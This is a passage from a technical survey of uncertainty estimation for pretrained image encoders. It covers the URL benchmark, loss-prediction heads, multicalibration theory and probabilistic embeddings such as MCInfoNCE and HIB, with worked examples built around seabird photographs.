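Most of the models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but across all the trained models, the rank correlation between R-AUROC on ImageNet and R-AUROC on the unseen datasets, which included birds and cars, was only 0.09. There was no relationship even among models that used the same method. In contrast, encoders with a higher Recall@1 on ImageNet tended to have a higher Recall@1 on the unseen datasets.

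A likely reason is that a score can do well on ImageNet by reflecting which classes are easy to confuse. If two dog breeds are hard to tell apart, giving every picture of either breed a high uncertainty score will catch many errors, but this doesn't help on a dataset of car models. A score that responds to information missing from the picture should still work there, because pictures of cars can also be cropped or blurred.

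The cropping test fits this explanation. On ImageNet pictures, Kirchhof and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between a model's success rate on the test and its downstream R-AUROC. The nature reserve could run the same test on its own unlabelled seabird photographs before choosing a model, but the correlation is weak enough that the model with the better test result would often not have the better R-AUROC.

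### The trade-off with Recall@1

For 15 of the 22 combinations of method and encoder, R-AUROC and Recall@1 were negatively correlated across the tuning runs. Choosing settings for better uncertainty estimates could therefore reduce Recall@1 substantially. For HIB on ViT-Medium, switching from the best setting for Recall@1 to the best setting for R-AUROC lowered Recall@1 by 0.21 and raised R-AUROC by 0.01.

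Yet HIB on ViT-Medium is also one of five combinations in which the two metrics were moderately positively correlated over all the runs. The others were InfoNCE and MCInfoNCE on ResNet-50, and HET-XL and nivMF on ViT-Medium. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore leave open whether good representations and good uncertainty scores conflict in general. Each correlation is based on only about a dozen runs, so the count of 15 is rough.

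Kirchhof attributes the trade-off to training, because the two goals require conflicting changes to the encoder's weights. Some of it could also come from the metric, because changing the encoder changes which errors the score has to rank. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because training changed the encoder and the score together.

### A few labels can replace a pretrained score

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested how many labelled pictures a model needs to match a pretrained score. They continued training several of the models on one, two, five or ten pictures of each test class, then evaluated the models on other pictures of the same classes. Ordinary cross-entropy training matched the best transferred scores with between two and five pictures per class.

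Labelling two pictures per class takes 200 photographs for the birds, 196 for the cars, and more than 22,000 for the online products. If two per class were also enough for a seabird colony with twelve species, the reserve could match the best pretrained score of 2023 by labelling 24 photographs. It would also have to know all the species in advance, which a pretrained score doesn't require.

Most of the other pretrained models also improved with the extra pictures, though the results were noisy and some models did not improve. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute this to the simple set-up, which reused the pretraining settings instead of methods designed for small amounts of data.

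### How unseen the datasets were

The models never trained on the bird, car or product photographs, but Kirchhof and colleagues used some of them to choose the learning rate, the stopping point and other settings. They chose the settings by R-AUROC on validation classes from the half of each dataset not used for testing. For the birds, these were labelled photographs of 50 species outside the test set. A user with only ImageNet cannot do this, and the correlation of 0.09 suggests that tuning on ImageNet's own R-AUROC would be a poor substitute. The reported results are therefore probably somewhat better than a user with no downstream labels would get.

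Giving every method the same number of tuning runs also favored those with fewer settings. Cross-entropy has only a learning rate to tune, while SNGP has many settings, and Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs may have missed good combinations. A low ranking is therefore weaker evidence against SNGP than against cross-entropy.

The subjects partly overlapped with the models' training data, since ImageNet-1k contains many kinds of birds, as well as sports cars, convertibles and everyday objects. The benchmark mostly tests whether a score still works when familiar categories are divided more finely, which is also hard. It does not test transfer to a different kind of image. Kondylatos and colleagues later tested this and found that scores pretrained on ImageNet performed worse than random guessing on satellite images.

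### The best result so far

In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof and colleagues raised the average on the three datasets to 0.608 with an improved form of loss prediction. They used a larger Vision Transformer, ViT-Base, and pretrained the uncertainty score on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million pictures in more than 21,000 classes. The score of 0.608 appears to be the best published result on the protocol as of late 2026. A variant with a different optimizer reached 0.614, but they suspect this was chance because they had tried many variants.

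The larger dataset seems to account for much of the gain. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised R-AUROC by 0.028, with a variation of 0.014 between seeds. The changes to the training method raised it by 0.021, with a variation of 0.030, so their effect on R-AUROC could be zero. The new model also used one set of default training settings, so its result depends less on tuning with downstream labels.

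The same paper tests class entropy again by comparing the pretrained score with the entropy of the 21,000-class classifier on the same frozen encoder, so both scores rank the same errors.

| Dataset | Pretrained score | Entropy of the 21,000-class classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| Cars-196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |

The entropy averages 0.584, which is higher than any of the eleven methods scored in the 2023 test, although the encoders differ, so the comparison is inexact. It also beats the pretrained score on five of the twelve unseen datasets in the paper. Class entropy may have failed in 2023 partly because 1,000 classes were too few to describe the new pictures. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the entropy impractical, because the classifier alone has 17 million parameters and a model trained without class labels has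 no such classifier.

Newer studies often use other tests. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026), for example, checks whether an uncertainty score ranks the retrieval errors that frozen image-text matching models make on unseen datasets. Its results are not comparable with an R-AUROC of 0.608 because the models and the errors differ.

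## Uncertainty learned by predicting the model's own loss

Loss prediction was one of the two best methods in the 2023 test, and an improved form of it produced the 0.608 average. It treats uncertainty as a regression problem. A small network called the uncertainty head learns to predict the main model's loss on x from the representation e(x). During training the true label is available, so the actual loss can serve as the target. For a new photograph, which has no label, the predicted loss serves as the uncertainty score u(x).

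### The squared-error objective

A classifier's usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. The loss is 0.22 if that probability is 80% and 2.30 if it is 10%. Write ℓ(x, y) for this loss. Training then minimizes the sum

ℓ(x, y) + (u(e(x)) − ℓ(x, y))²,

averaged over the training pictures. The first term trains the classifier and the second trains the head. In the second term, ℓ counts as a fixed number. Otherwise training could shrink the gap by changing the classifier until its loss matched the head's output.

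The head doesn't receive the label, so it can't predict the exact loss on a single photograph. Suppose many blurred photographs of small brown birds have nearly the same representation, and the classifier's loss is 0.2 on half of them and 1.8 on the other half. The mean, 1.0, minimizes the squared error, so the head learns to predict the expected loss, which is how decision theory defines uncertainty.

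The head outputs a single number and needs no list of classes, so the nature reserve can also run it on its seabirds. However, that number predicts the loss of an ImageNet classifier, which means little for a species outside ImageNet. The method assumes that whatever in e(x) is associated with a high loss on ImageNet, such as missing detail, is also associated with misplaced representations on other images.

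In his thesis, Kirchhof argues that the choice of loss determines what counts as an error. A user with some labelled data could therefore train the head further on the loss that matters for their task.

### Origin in active learning

In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) developed loss prediction to decide which pictures people should label. In active learning, researchers train a model on a small labelled set, use it to choose more pictures to label, and train again. Yoo and Kweon started with 1,000 random pictures and in each round added the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss. Their loss-prediction head used features from several layers of the main network.

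The first objective, squared error, worked badly. A classifier's loss falls during training, so the head mostly adapted to the falling average and learned little about which pictures were harder than others. The objective that replaced squared error only compares pairs of pictures. The table shows the final results on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Random choice | Highest entropy | Highest predicted loss |
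|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (accuracy) | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| Human pose estimation (share of body points located correctly) | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.805 |

The gain over entropy is only 0.4 percentage points in classification, but 1.2 points in object detection and 1.5 in pose estimation. A classifier's probabilities already give a reasonable estimate of its loss. In the other two tasks, Yoo and Kweon had to devise their own entropy measures. The one for object detection, for example, did not account for errors in the position of the boxes drawn around objects. In pose estimation, the predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual loss, compared with 0.45 for the entropy.

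### DEUP and the epistemic part of the loss

A high expected loss is a poor reason to label a picture if the picture is hopelessly blurred, because the label will not make similar pictures any easier. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, therefore divide the expected loss into two parts. The aleatoric part is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. The rest is the excess risk, which they use as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If r(x) is the output of a loss predictor and a(x) an estimate of the aleatoric part, the score is

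u(x) = r(x) − a(x).

Suppose a model estimates a bird's wing length from a photograph, and the loss is the squared error. Among birds that look like the one in the photograph, wing length has a mean of 60 mm and a variance of 4 mm². If the model predicts 63 mm, its expected loss is 4 + (63 − 60)² = 13. The aleatoric part is 4, and the epistemic part, which a better model could remove, is 9.

The hard part is finding a(x). If the data contain no noise, it is zero. If the same input can be measured several times, as biologists do with repeated assays, the variance of the measurements is an estimate of a(x). In other cases, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and accept that u(x) will overstate the epistemic uncertainty. Most image datasets are in this last group because they have only one label per picture.

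An ensemble looks certain when all its networks make the same systematic mistake, but a loss predictor can still learn that such predictions tend to be wrong.

Lahlou and colleagues train their loss predictor on errors that the main model made on data outside its training set. The model's errors on its training set are too small, because it has already fitted those examples, so a predictor trained on them generally underestimates the uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues criticize Yoo and Kweon's method for this reason.

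Lahlou and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used the house numbers of SVHN as foreign data, for which the correct answer was "none of the ten classes". To obtain errors on unfamiliar pictures without using foreign data, they trained classifiers on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and recorded their errors on the others. DEUP's score had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual loss on the house numbers, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. Both methods distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.933. DEUP's predictor also received an estimate of how densely the training data covered each input and a variance from another uncertainty method, so the result does not show what a head could do with e(x) alone. The test also does not evaluate the subtraction, since a(x) was zero throughout.

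The difference is better for choosing which photographs the reserve should label. But if the reserve wants to keep unreliable photographs out of its search results, a badly blurred photograph of a bird should keep its high uncertainty score.

### Separating the head from the encoder

In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof and colleagues predict the loss without subtracting anything from it. Their first change addresses the trade-off between R-AUROC and Recall@1 seen in the 2023 test. When the classifier and the head train a shared encoder, their gradients push its weights in conflicting directions. The earlier implementation dealt with this by stopping training early, after about 12 passes through the data in the example they show.

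Kirchhof and colleagues put a stop-gradient between the encoder and the head, so the head still receives e(x) but its gradients no longer reach the encoder. Yoo and Kweon had already done this in image classification, but only after 120 of 200 passes through the data, while Kirchhof and colleagues do it from the start. Recall@1 on the unseen bird, car and product datasets was 0.065 higher than with joint training, and the uncertainty score was no worse.

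The separation also speeds up training. Once the encoder and the classifier are frozen, both the head's input and the classifier's loss depend only on e(x). Kirchhof and colleagues therefore run every image through the encoder once, including the randomly cropped and recoloured versions used in training, and store the representations. Training the head on these stored vectors is up to 180 times faster. For ViT-Large, a bigger Vision Transformer than the ViT-Base used for their main results, seven passes through ImageNet-21k took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 18 days. The shorter time excludes computing the stored vectors.

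The head has two hidden layers of 512 units each. For ViT-Base, which has a 768-dimensional representation, this comes to about 0.66 million parameters, roughly 4% as many as the 21,000-class classifier has. Larger and smaller heads performed about the same.

Kirchhof and colleagues trained the head on ImageNet-21k, which had also trained the encoder and classifier, so Lahlou and colleagues' objection applies too. The ranking would not change if the classifier's losses were too low by the same amount on every picture, but if the classifier has memorized the labels of some ambiguous pictures, its loss on them is low, and the head learns to rate similar pictures as clear. Training the head on held-out pictures would avoid this.

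### Training the head to rank pictures

The last change replaces the squared error with Yoo and Kweon's comparison of pairs. The formula printed in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* has its sign reversed and would reward the wrong order. The correct penalty for a pair of pictures with scores u₁ and u₂ is

max(0, −s · (u₁ − u₂) + m),

where s is +1 if the first picture has the larger loss and −1 otherwise, and m is a margin, here 0.1. Suppose the losses are 2.0 and 0.5 and the scores are 0.30 and 0.35. The first picture has the larger loss, so s = +1, but its score is lower. The penalty is

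−(0.30 − 0.35) + 0.1 = 0.15.

Training raises the first score and lowers the second until the first is at least 0.1 higher, at which point the penalty is zero.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so the head no longer has to match the scale of the loss. Yoo and Kweon needed to avoid matching the scale because the classifier's loss kept falling during training. Kirchhof and colleagues freeze the classifier, but they still avoid it because a user may later fine-tune the head on a loss with a different scale. A head tied to the old scale would then produce large, harmful gradients.

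The ranking objective also changes what the head learns, and can make it underrate pictures on which the classifier is usually right but occasionally very wrong. Suppose the classifier's loss is always 1 on one kind of picture, while on another kind it is 0 in 90% of cases and 20 in the remaining 10%. The second kind has the higher expected loss, 2 instead of 1, so a head trained with squared error would score it higher. But when a picture of the first kind is compared with one of the second, the first has the larger loss 90% of the time, so a head trained with the ranking objective would score the first kind higher.

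The margin is the same for every pair, so the scores of two pictures with losses of 1.00 and 1.01 must also differ by 0.1. Kirchhof and colleagues tried exempting pairs with similar losses, but this made no measurable difference. Adding stronger artificial distortions to half the training pictures did not help either, and some distortions made the score worse.

### Results on unseen datasets

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the head on twelve datasets not used to train it. The table shows its R-AUROC on nine of them and its average over the three datasets of the *URL* benchmark, next to the entropy of the 21,000-class classifier on the same encoder.

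| Dataset | Uncertainty head | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 (small everyday images) | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same with more classes) | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Describable Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| Treeversity (plants) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
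| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |
| Average of birds, cars and products | 0.608 | 0.584 |

On other datasets, the head's best results are close to its R-AUROC of 0.791 on ImageNet-21k, but on SVHN it does no better than guessing. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the score transfers best to datasets similar to ImageNet-21k, and they expect a larger and more varied pretraining dataset to help. Kondylatos and colleagues later applied the approach to satellite images.

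The score seems to respond mainly to defects in the picture, and it hardly responds to unfamiliarity as such. It rose when Kirchhof and colleagues blurred pictures from the unseen datasets, covered parts of them with grey boxes, zoomed in or added noise, although zooming was the only one of these changes used in training. The score also separated ImageNet pictures that people had found ambiguous from the rest with an AUROC of 0.701.

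### Removing doubtful pictures from an image search

Kirchhof and colleagues also tested the score on a practical task, searching Oxford Pets for the picture most similar to a given one. The search returned the wrong breed for 22.8% of queries. When they rejected the 10% most uncertain queries of each breed, the error rate among the remaining queries fell to 19.6%. When they also removed the 10% most uncertain pictures of each breed from the database, it fell to 16.3%. On ImageNet-1k, the same two steps lowered the error rate from 38.2% to 34.3% and then to 30.7%.

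The first two figures for Oxford Pets imply that about 52% of the rejected queries would have had a wrong match, compared with 19.6% of the others. If every rejected query had had a wrong match, the error rate would have fallen to 14.2%. The score therefore achieved a little over a third of the improvement possible from rejecting a tenth of the queries.

Choosing the most uncertain tenth of each breed requires knowing the breeds, although Kirchhof and colleagues describe the procedure as fully unsupervised because the head needs no labels. Without labels, the reserve would have to remove the most uncertain tenth of all its photographs. If one species is usually far away or in poor light, this could remove most of its pictures, which would lower the error rate but make the species hard to find.

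### When a loss predictor can beat the model's own confidence

The scores for the head and the classifier's entropy differ by at most 0.05 on each of the twelve datasets, and their averages are 0.652 and 0.648, respectively. Although the head was trained for this purpose, it ranked errors hardly better than the entropy, which was already available from the classifier.

Similar results are common when the test data are familiar. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, including loss prediction and a variant that predicts whether the classifier's answer is correct. Most detected the classifier's mistakes with an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier's. Two methods, both of which predict a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better, but they lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required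 similar classification accuracy.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation. It considers a model that predicts the probability p(x) of one of two outcomes. If this probability is correct, it determines the expected loss. For the squared loss, the expected loss is p(x)(1 − p(x)), so a prediction of 90% implies an expected loss of 0.09. For the cross-entropy, the implied loss is the entropy of the prediction. A loss predictor is useful only if it is more accurate than this estimate, which requires no extra training.

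Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs a 90% probability of showing a wren, and 900 of them do. The classifier is calibrated on these photographs as a whole, but only 50 of the 100 taken at dusk show wrens.

| Photographs | Share showing wrens | Loss implied by the classifier | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at dusk (100) | 50% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| All others (900) | 94% | 0.09 | 0.054 |
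| Together (1,000) | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A loss predictor that can detect darkness can output 0.41 for the dusk photographs and 0.054 for the others. These estimates are better than the classifier's own because the classifier is calibrated overall but not within each group. Calibration that also holds within groups is called multicalibration. Detecting darkness can also improve the classifier itself. If the classifier gave the dusk photographs a probability of 50%, its average loss on them would fall from 0.41 to 0.25, its own estimate of that loss would be correct, and the loss predictor could not improve on it.

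Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let adv be the largest reduction in squared error, relative to the model's own estimate of its loss, that any loss predictor in a chosen family achieves. Let MCE be the multicalibration error, the largest average gap between outcomes and predictions that tests built from the same family can find, where each test weights the inputs in its own way. Then

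½ · adv ≤ MCE ≤ √adv′,

where adv′ is the same quantity as adv for a slightly larger family, which also contains blends of each loss predictor with the model's own estimate. If some loss predictor has a clear advantage, the left-hand inequality shows that the model is miscalibrated on some identifiable group. If the model is badly miscalibrated on such a group, the right-hand inequality shows that some loss predictor has an advantage.

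So either an uncertainty head on top of e(x) gives little advantage over the classifier's own estimate, or the classifier has failed to use information available in e(x). The first should be true for a well-trained classifier, which is consistent with the entropy's slight lead on ImageNet-21k itself (0.798 to 0.791).

Experiments on credit default and bank marketing data, both tabular, are consistent with the theorem. Loss predictors had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, and the advantage was larger within the groups where those models were worst calibrated. They had almost no advantage over the well-calibrated models, which were logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks.

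The correspondence does not cover every fault. A model that always predicts 50% has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, so it estimates its own loss perfectly even if the true frequency is 90%, and no predictor of that loss can reveal the fault. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that each miss different faults.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, apply this result to classifiers that may decline to answer. They measure how badly a classifier's confidence ranks its mistakes by how much better a loss predictor is at finding them. In their CIFAR-100 tests, temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a single constant, improved calibration in three network types but barely changed how well the networks ranked their mistakes. Averaging five networks improved the ranking most.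 A loss-prediction head can also change the ranking, because it can give different scores to two pictures with the same top probability.

The theorem assumes two classes and is about the squared error of the predicted loss, not the ranking. It also compares the head and the classifier on the same distribution of data, so it doesn't determine which will rank seabird photographs better.

Since the two rank errors about equally well on the unseen datasets, the head's main advantage is that the user can discard the much larger classifier once the head is trained. But Kirchhof and colleagues needed a classifier to train the head, and they leave other kinds of pretraining to future work. Loss prediction is also useful for tasks such as outlining objects, where a model may not provide an estimate of its own loss.

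A loss predictor can also do better if it has information that the main model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere and also has its patients' medical histories. The extra information could also be a representation from a second, more powerful pretrained model. The reserve's camera records the time and exposure of every photograph, and a head that also received these could identify doubtful pictures that a head given only e(x) would miss.

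## Representations as probability distributions

MCInfoNCE, which matched loss prediction in the 2023 test, needs neither a classifier nor class labels. It belongs to a family of methods that replace the single vector e(x) with a probabilistic representation, which is a probability distribution over vectors. The encoder outputs the distribution's centre, which serves as the ordinary representation, and its spread, which serves as the uncertainty score. A sharp photograph of a wren gets a narrow distribution among the other wrens, while a blurred photograph of a small brown bird gets a wide one that covers both wrens and dunnocks.

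The training data contain no labels for ambiguity, so the encoder has to learn the spread of each distribution from the same image comparisons it uses to learn the centre.

### Hedged Instance Embeddings

Researchers had already used distributions to represent words, so that "composer" could cover a wider area than "Bach". *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh et al., 2018) applied the idea to images with a method called HIB. For example, a picture might show two handwritten digits, the first mostly covered and the second clearly a 7. If the first could be a 1 or a 4, an ordinary encoder has to place the picture at a single point near the 17s, near the 47s or somewhere in between. HIB can represent it with a distribution that covers both groups.

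HIB predicts a Gaussian distribution for each picture, or a mixture of several. To compare two pictures, it draws eight vectors from each distribution and averages a match probability over all 64 pairs:

p(match | x₁, x₂) ≈ (1/64) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(b − a‖z₁ᵢ − z₂ⱼ‖),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are learned. Training raises this probability for pictures of the same class and lowers it for the others. An additional term pulls every distribution towards a standard Gaussian, which keeps the distributions from shrinking to points. In one test on three-digit pictures, the rank correlation between certainty and accuracy on uncovered digits was −0.08 without this term and 0.69 with it.

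The uncertainty score is the probability that a picture fails to match itself, 1 − p(match | x, x). The score is high when the picture's distribution is wide, because two vectors drawn from that distribution often lie far apart.

With two-dimensional representations, HIB raised the share of partly covered two-digit pictures identified correctly from 58.3% to 76.0%. The gain on uncovered pictures was less than one percentage point. The large gain depended on using so few dimensions, since ordinary vectors worked almost perfectly with more. In preliminary experiments, its uncertainty score detected the ambiguity of covered digits well but was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, in this case digit combinations absent from the training data.

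### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

Many encoders compare vectors only by their angle, so one can treat all the vectors as points on the surface of a sphere. The usual counterpart of the Gaussian there is the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, with the density

p(z) = C(κ) · exp(κ μ·z).

Here μ is the centre, μ·z is the cosine of the angle between z and the centre, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The concentration κ controls the spread. At κ = 0, every direction is equally likely, and as κ grows, the distribution shrinks towards a point. The density at the centre is 2.7 times the density 60 degrees away when κ = 2, and about 22,000 times when κ = 20. The uncertainty score is 1/κ.

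The same κ describes a tighter distribution in an encoder with fewer dimensions. With κ = 20, vectors drawn from the distribution have an average cosine of about 0.80 with the centre in ten dimensions, but only about 0.01 in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50, because there are many more directions away from the centre. A user can therefore rank pictures by the κ of one encoder but shouldn't compare the values across encoders.

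### How MCInfoNCE works

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, derived MCInfoNCE from InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that served as a baseline in the 2023 test. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, which here means averaging over random draws. One training step works as follows:

1. Cut two crops from the same photograph, and take crops of M other photographs.
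2. Let the encoder predict a centre and a concentration for each crop.
3. Draw K vectors from each crop's distribution.
4. For each of the K draws, compute how similar the first crop's vector is to its partner's, as a share of its similarity to all the candidates.
5. Average the K shares and take the negative logarithm.

Apart from a constant, the loss is

L = −log [ (1/K) Σₖ exp(c zₖ·zₖ⁺) / ( exp(c zₖ·zₖ⁺) + Σₘ exp(c zₖ·zₘₖ⁻) ) ],

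where zₖ comes from the first crop, zₖ⁺ from its partner and zₘₖ⁻ from the m-th other photograph. The constant c determines how quickly similarity falls with the angle.

Suppose a crop shows only brown feathers. In the training data, the partner of such a crop clearly shows a wren half the time and a dunnock the other half. Suppose the share in step 4 is 0.9 when the drawn vector lies near the partner and 0.01 when it lies near the other species. The encoder can place the crop precisely among the wrens or spread it evenly over both species. The table gives the average loss in each case.

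| Crop | Precise, among the wrens | Spread over both species |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wren, partner always a wren | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Brown feathers, partner equally often a wren or a dunnock | 2.36 | 0.79 |

The loss heavily penalizes a precise guess that is wrong, so the wide distribution has the lower loss for the ambiguous crop, while the narrow one has the lower loss for the clear crop. A vMF distribution has only one peak, so in practice the wide distribution also has to cover the area between the two species.

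This works only because the loss averages before taking the logarithm. If it averaged the logarithms instead, spreading the ambiguous crop would also give a loss of 2.36, and in general no distribution could have a lower loss than the best single point. Kirchhof and colleagues printed the MCInfoNCE formula in *URL* with the average outside the logarithm. Taken literally, that formula does not reward the encoder for widening a distribution.

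### When the spread is provably correct

A loss that rewards hedging does not necessarily produce the right amount of it. To define the right amount, Kirchhof and colleagues assume that every picture x arises from a hidden vector z that describes the scene. Taking the picture may lose information, so several hidden vectors could have produced the same x. The posterior P(z | x) is the distribution of these vectors given the picture, and a predicted distribution is correct if it equals the posterior.

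The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The hidden vectors lie on a sphere and are spread evenly over it.
- The hidden vector of a picture's partner follows a vMF distribution around the picture's own, with a known concentration c. Those of the other pictures are random.
- Every posterior is a vMF distribution with its own centre μ(x) and concentration κ(x).
- The encoder also predicts vMF distributions on a sphere of the same dimension, and together they cover it evenly.

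As the number of other pictures M goes to infinity, an encoder that minimizes the exact loss satisfies

μ̂(x) = R μ(x) and κ̂(x) = κ(x),

where the hats mark the encoder's predictions and R is one rotation or reflection shared by all pictures. So the encoder recovers the true level of ambiguity without ever receiving it as a label. Zimmermann and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for ordinary InfoNCE in 2021, for pictures that lose no information.

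The proof first shows that the loss is lowest when the predicted distributions give the correct probability that any two pictures are partners. For vMF distributions, this probability depends only on the angle between the two centres and on the two concentrations. When a picture is compared with itself, the angle is zero and the probability strictly increases with the concentration κ, so only the true κ gives the correct value. Once the concentrations are known, the same argument determines the angles between centres, and these determine the centres up to a rotation or reflection.

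Real photographs violate most of these assumptions. Collections contain far more pictures of some species than of others, so the hidden vectors are not evenly spread. The covered digit has a posterior with two peaks, one at 17 and one at 47. Kirchhof expects the argument to extend to such mixtures, but he did not work out the details. A vMF distribution also spreads equally in all directions, but a photograph taken from behind may hide a bird's face and still show its tail clearly.

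Cropping causes a similar problem for the partners. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that earlier theories assume either that all hidden properties vary equally between partners or that some stay fixed, while in practice crops may be only a few pixels wide. To make the theory more realistic, they generalized the loss to allow unequal variation. This recovered more of the lost information on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but lowered downstream accuracy.

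The proof also requires partners to lose information independently. Two crops of a blurred photograph, however, share the blur, and an encoder may be able to use it to match them. The theorem applies only to pictures that can occur in the training distribution, so it guarantees nothing about the reserve's seabirds if the encoder never trained on anything like them.

*Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026), a later paper that applies Gaussian representations to medical images, makes a weaker claim. It interprets the spread as ambiguity that comes from the differences between views, but does not claim that the spread recovers the true distribution of those differences.

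### Tests on synthetic data and on human labels

Kirchhof and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with known posteriors. They used randomly initialized networks to assign each ten-dimensional input a centre and a concentration, generated partners from these, and trained a separate encoder on the resulting data. For true concentrations between 16 and 32, the predicted concentrations had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true ones. For clearer inputs, with true concentrations between 64 and 128, the correlation was 0.64 and the encoder was strongly overconfident. They attribute this to the finite number of draws, which biases the estimate of the loss.

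The method still worked when some of its assumptions were wrong. The rank correlation for the spread was 0.70 when the true posteriors were Gaussian and 0.66 when they were Laplace, compared with 0.75 when they were vMF. The method performed considerably worse when the hidden vectors had 40 or more dimensions, which Kirchhof and colleagues attributed to the way they generated the data.

They then used CIFAR-10H, the everyday images with around 50 human labels each. They paired pictures of the same class instead of two crops, drawing the class from the human votes. The table compares three losses by the rank correlation of their scores with the known answer in each test.

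| Loss | True concentration (synthetic) | Disagreement between people | Amount of cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIB | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| ELK | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

HIB failed completely on the synthetic data but matched MCInfoNCE on photographs, while ELK did best on the synthetic data and worst on photographs. How well a method recovers the posterior in a controlled setting therefore poorly predicts how well it will work on photographs. The comparison used adapted versions of HIB and ELK, and its version of HIB omitted that method's additional term, so the original HIB might have done better on the synthetic data.

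The cropping result is also somewhat optimistic, because Kirchhof and colleagues used the same measure on validation images to decide which stage of training to keep. The correlation with human disagreement is modest, but it hardly depended on having many labels per image. Training with the standard CIFAR-10 labels, one per image, gave a correlation of 0.28.

A distribution also allows searches that a single score does not. For a given photograph, the reserve could retrieve every picture whose centre lies in the region that contains that photograph's hidden vector with 95% probability. The search would return a few pictures of wrens for a clear photograph of a wren, and a larger set with several species for a blurred photograph of a bird.

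### What ELK, nivMF and HET-XL let vary

The other probabilistic methods in the 2023 test differ in the shape of the spread and in how they compare distributions.

| Method | Spread of a picture | Spread of a class | Random draws in training | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCInfoNCE | One concentration | None | Yes | No |
| ELK | One concentration | One concentration | No | Yes |
| nivMF | One concentration | One concentration per dimension | Yes | Yes |
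| HET-XL | Covariance matrix | None | Yes | Yes |

ELK, the expected likelihood kernel, measures the overlap of a picture's distribution ζ with a class's distribution ρ:

s(ζ, ρ) = log ∫ ζ(z) ρ(z) dz.

For two vMF distributions this integral has an exact solution, so ELK needs no random draws.

Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues (2022) developed nivMF in *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* because classes vary more in some respects than in others. For example, male and female cardinals differ greatly in colour but little in beak shape. nivMF can capture this by giving each class a separate concentration for each dimension. The overlap between distributions then has no exact solution, so the method estimates it from random samples, and five were enough in their experiments. Each image still has only one concentration, so nivMF cannot represent that a particular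 photograph hides the beak.

*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) introduces HET-XL, which predicts a Gaussian over the representation of each image. The Gaussian's covariance matrix describes how uncertain the representation is in each direction and how the uncertainties in different directions are related. A full matrix would be too large to predict, so HET-XL uses a simplified form. An earlier method, HET, placed the noise on the class scores, so its parameter count grew with the number of classes. For a large network trained on ImageNet-21k, HET increased the number of parameters by 88%, while HET-XL increased it by only 8%.

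Ranking images by uncertainty requires reducing the covariance matrix to a single number. One option in the 2023 test was the determinant, which is the product of the variances when the directions are independent. An image with variances of 4 and 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with variances of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25. The first image therefore ranks as less uncertain, even though its representation could be badly misplaced in one direction.

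All of these methods assign one distribution to the whole image. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) instead hides parts of an image and predicts a distribution for the representation of each hidden part, so the uncertainty varies across the image. But that uncertainty is about the hidden parts, and the reserve wants to know how ambiguous the visible image is.

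### Why the spread also absorbs training difficulty

A wide distribution lowers the loss whenever a precise one would often be wrong, whatever the reason. Suppose a sharp photograph of a wren is mislabelled as a dunnock. An encoder trained on class labels can reduce the resulting loss by widening the distribution, just as it would for a blurred photograph. It can do the same for a species that appears too rarely in the training data to be placed well. More training pictures would fix the poor placement, so the spread then includes epistemic uncertainty as well as ambiguity.

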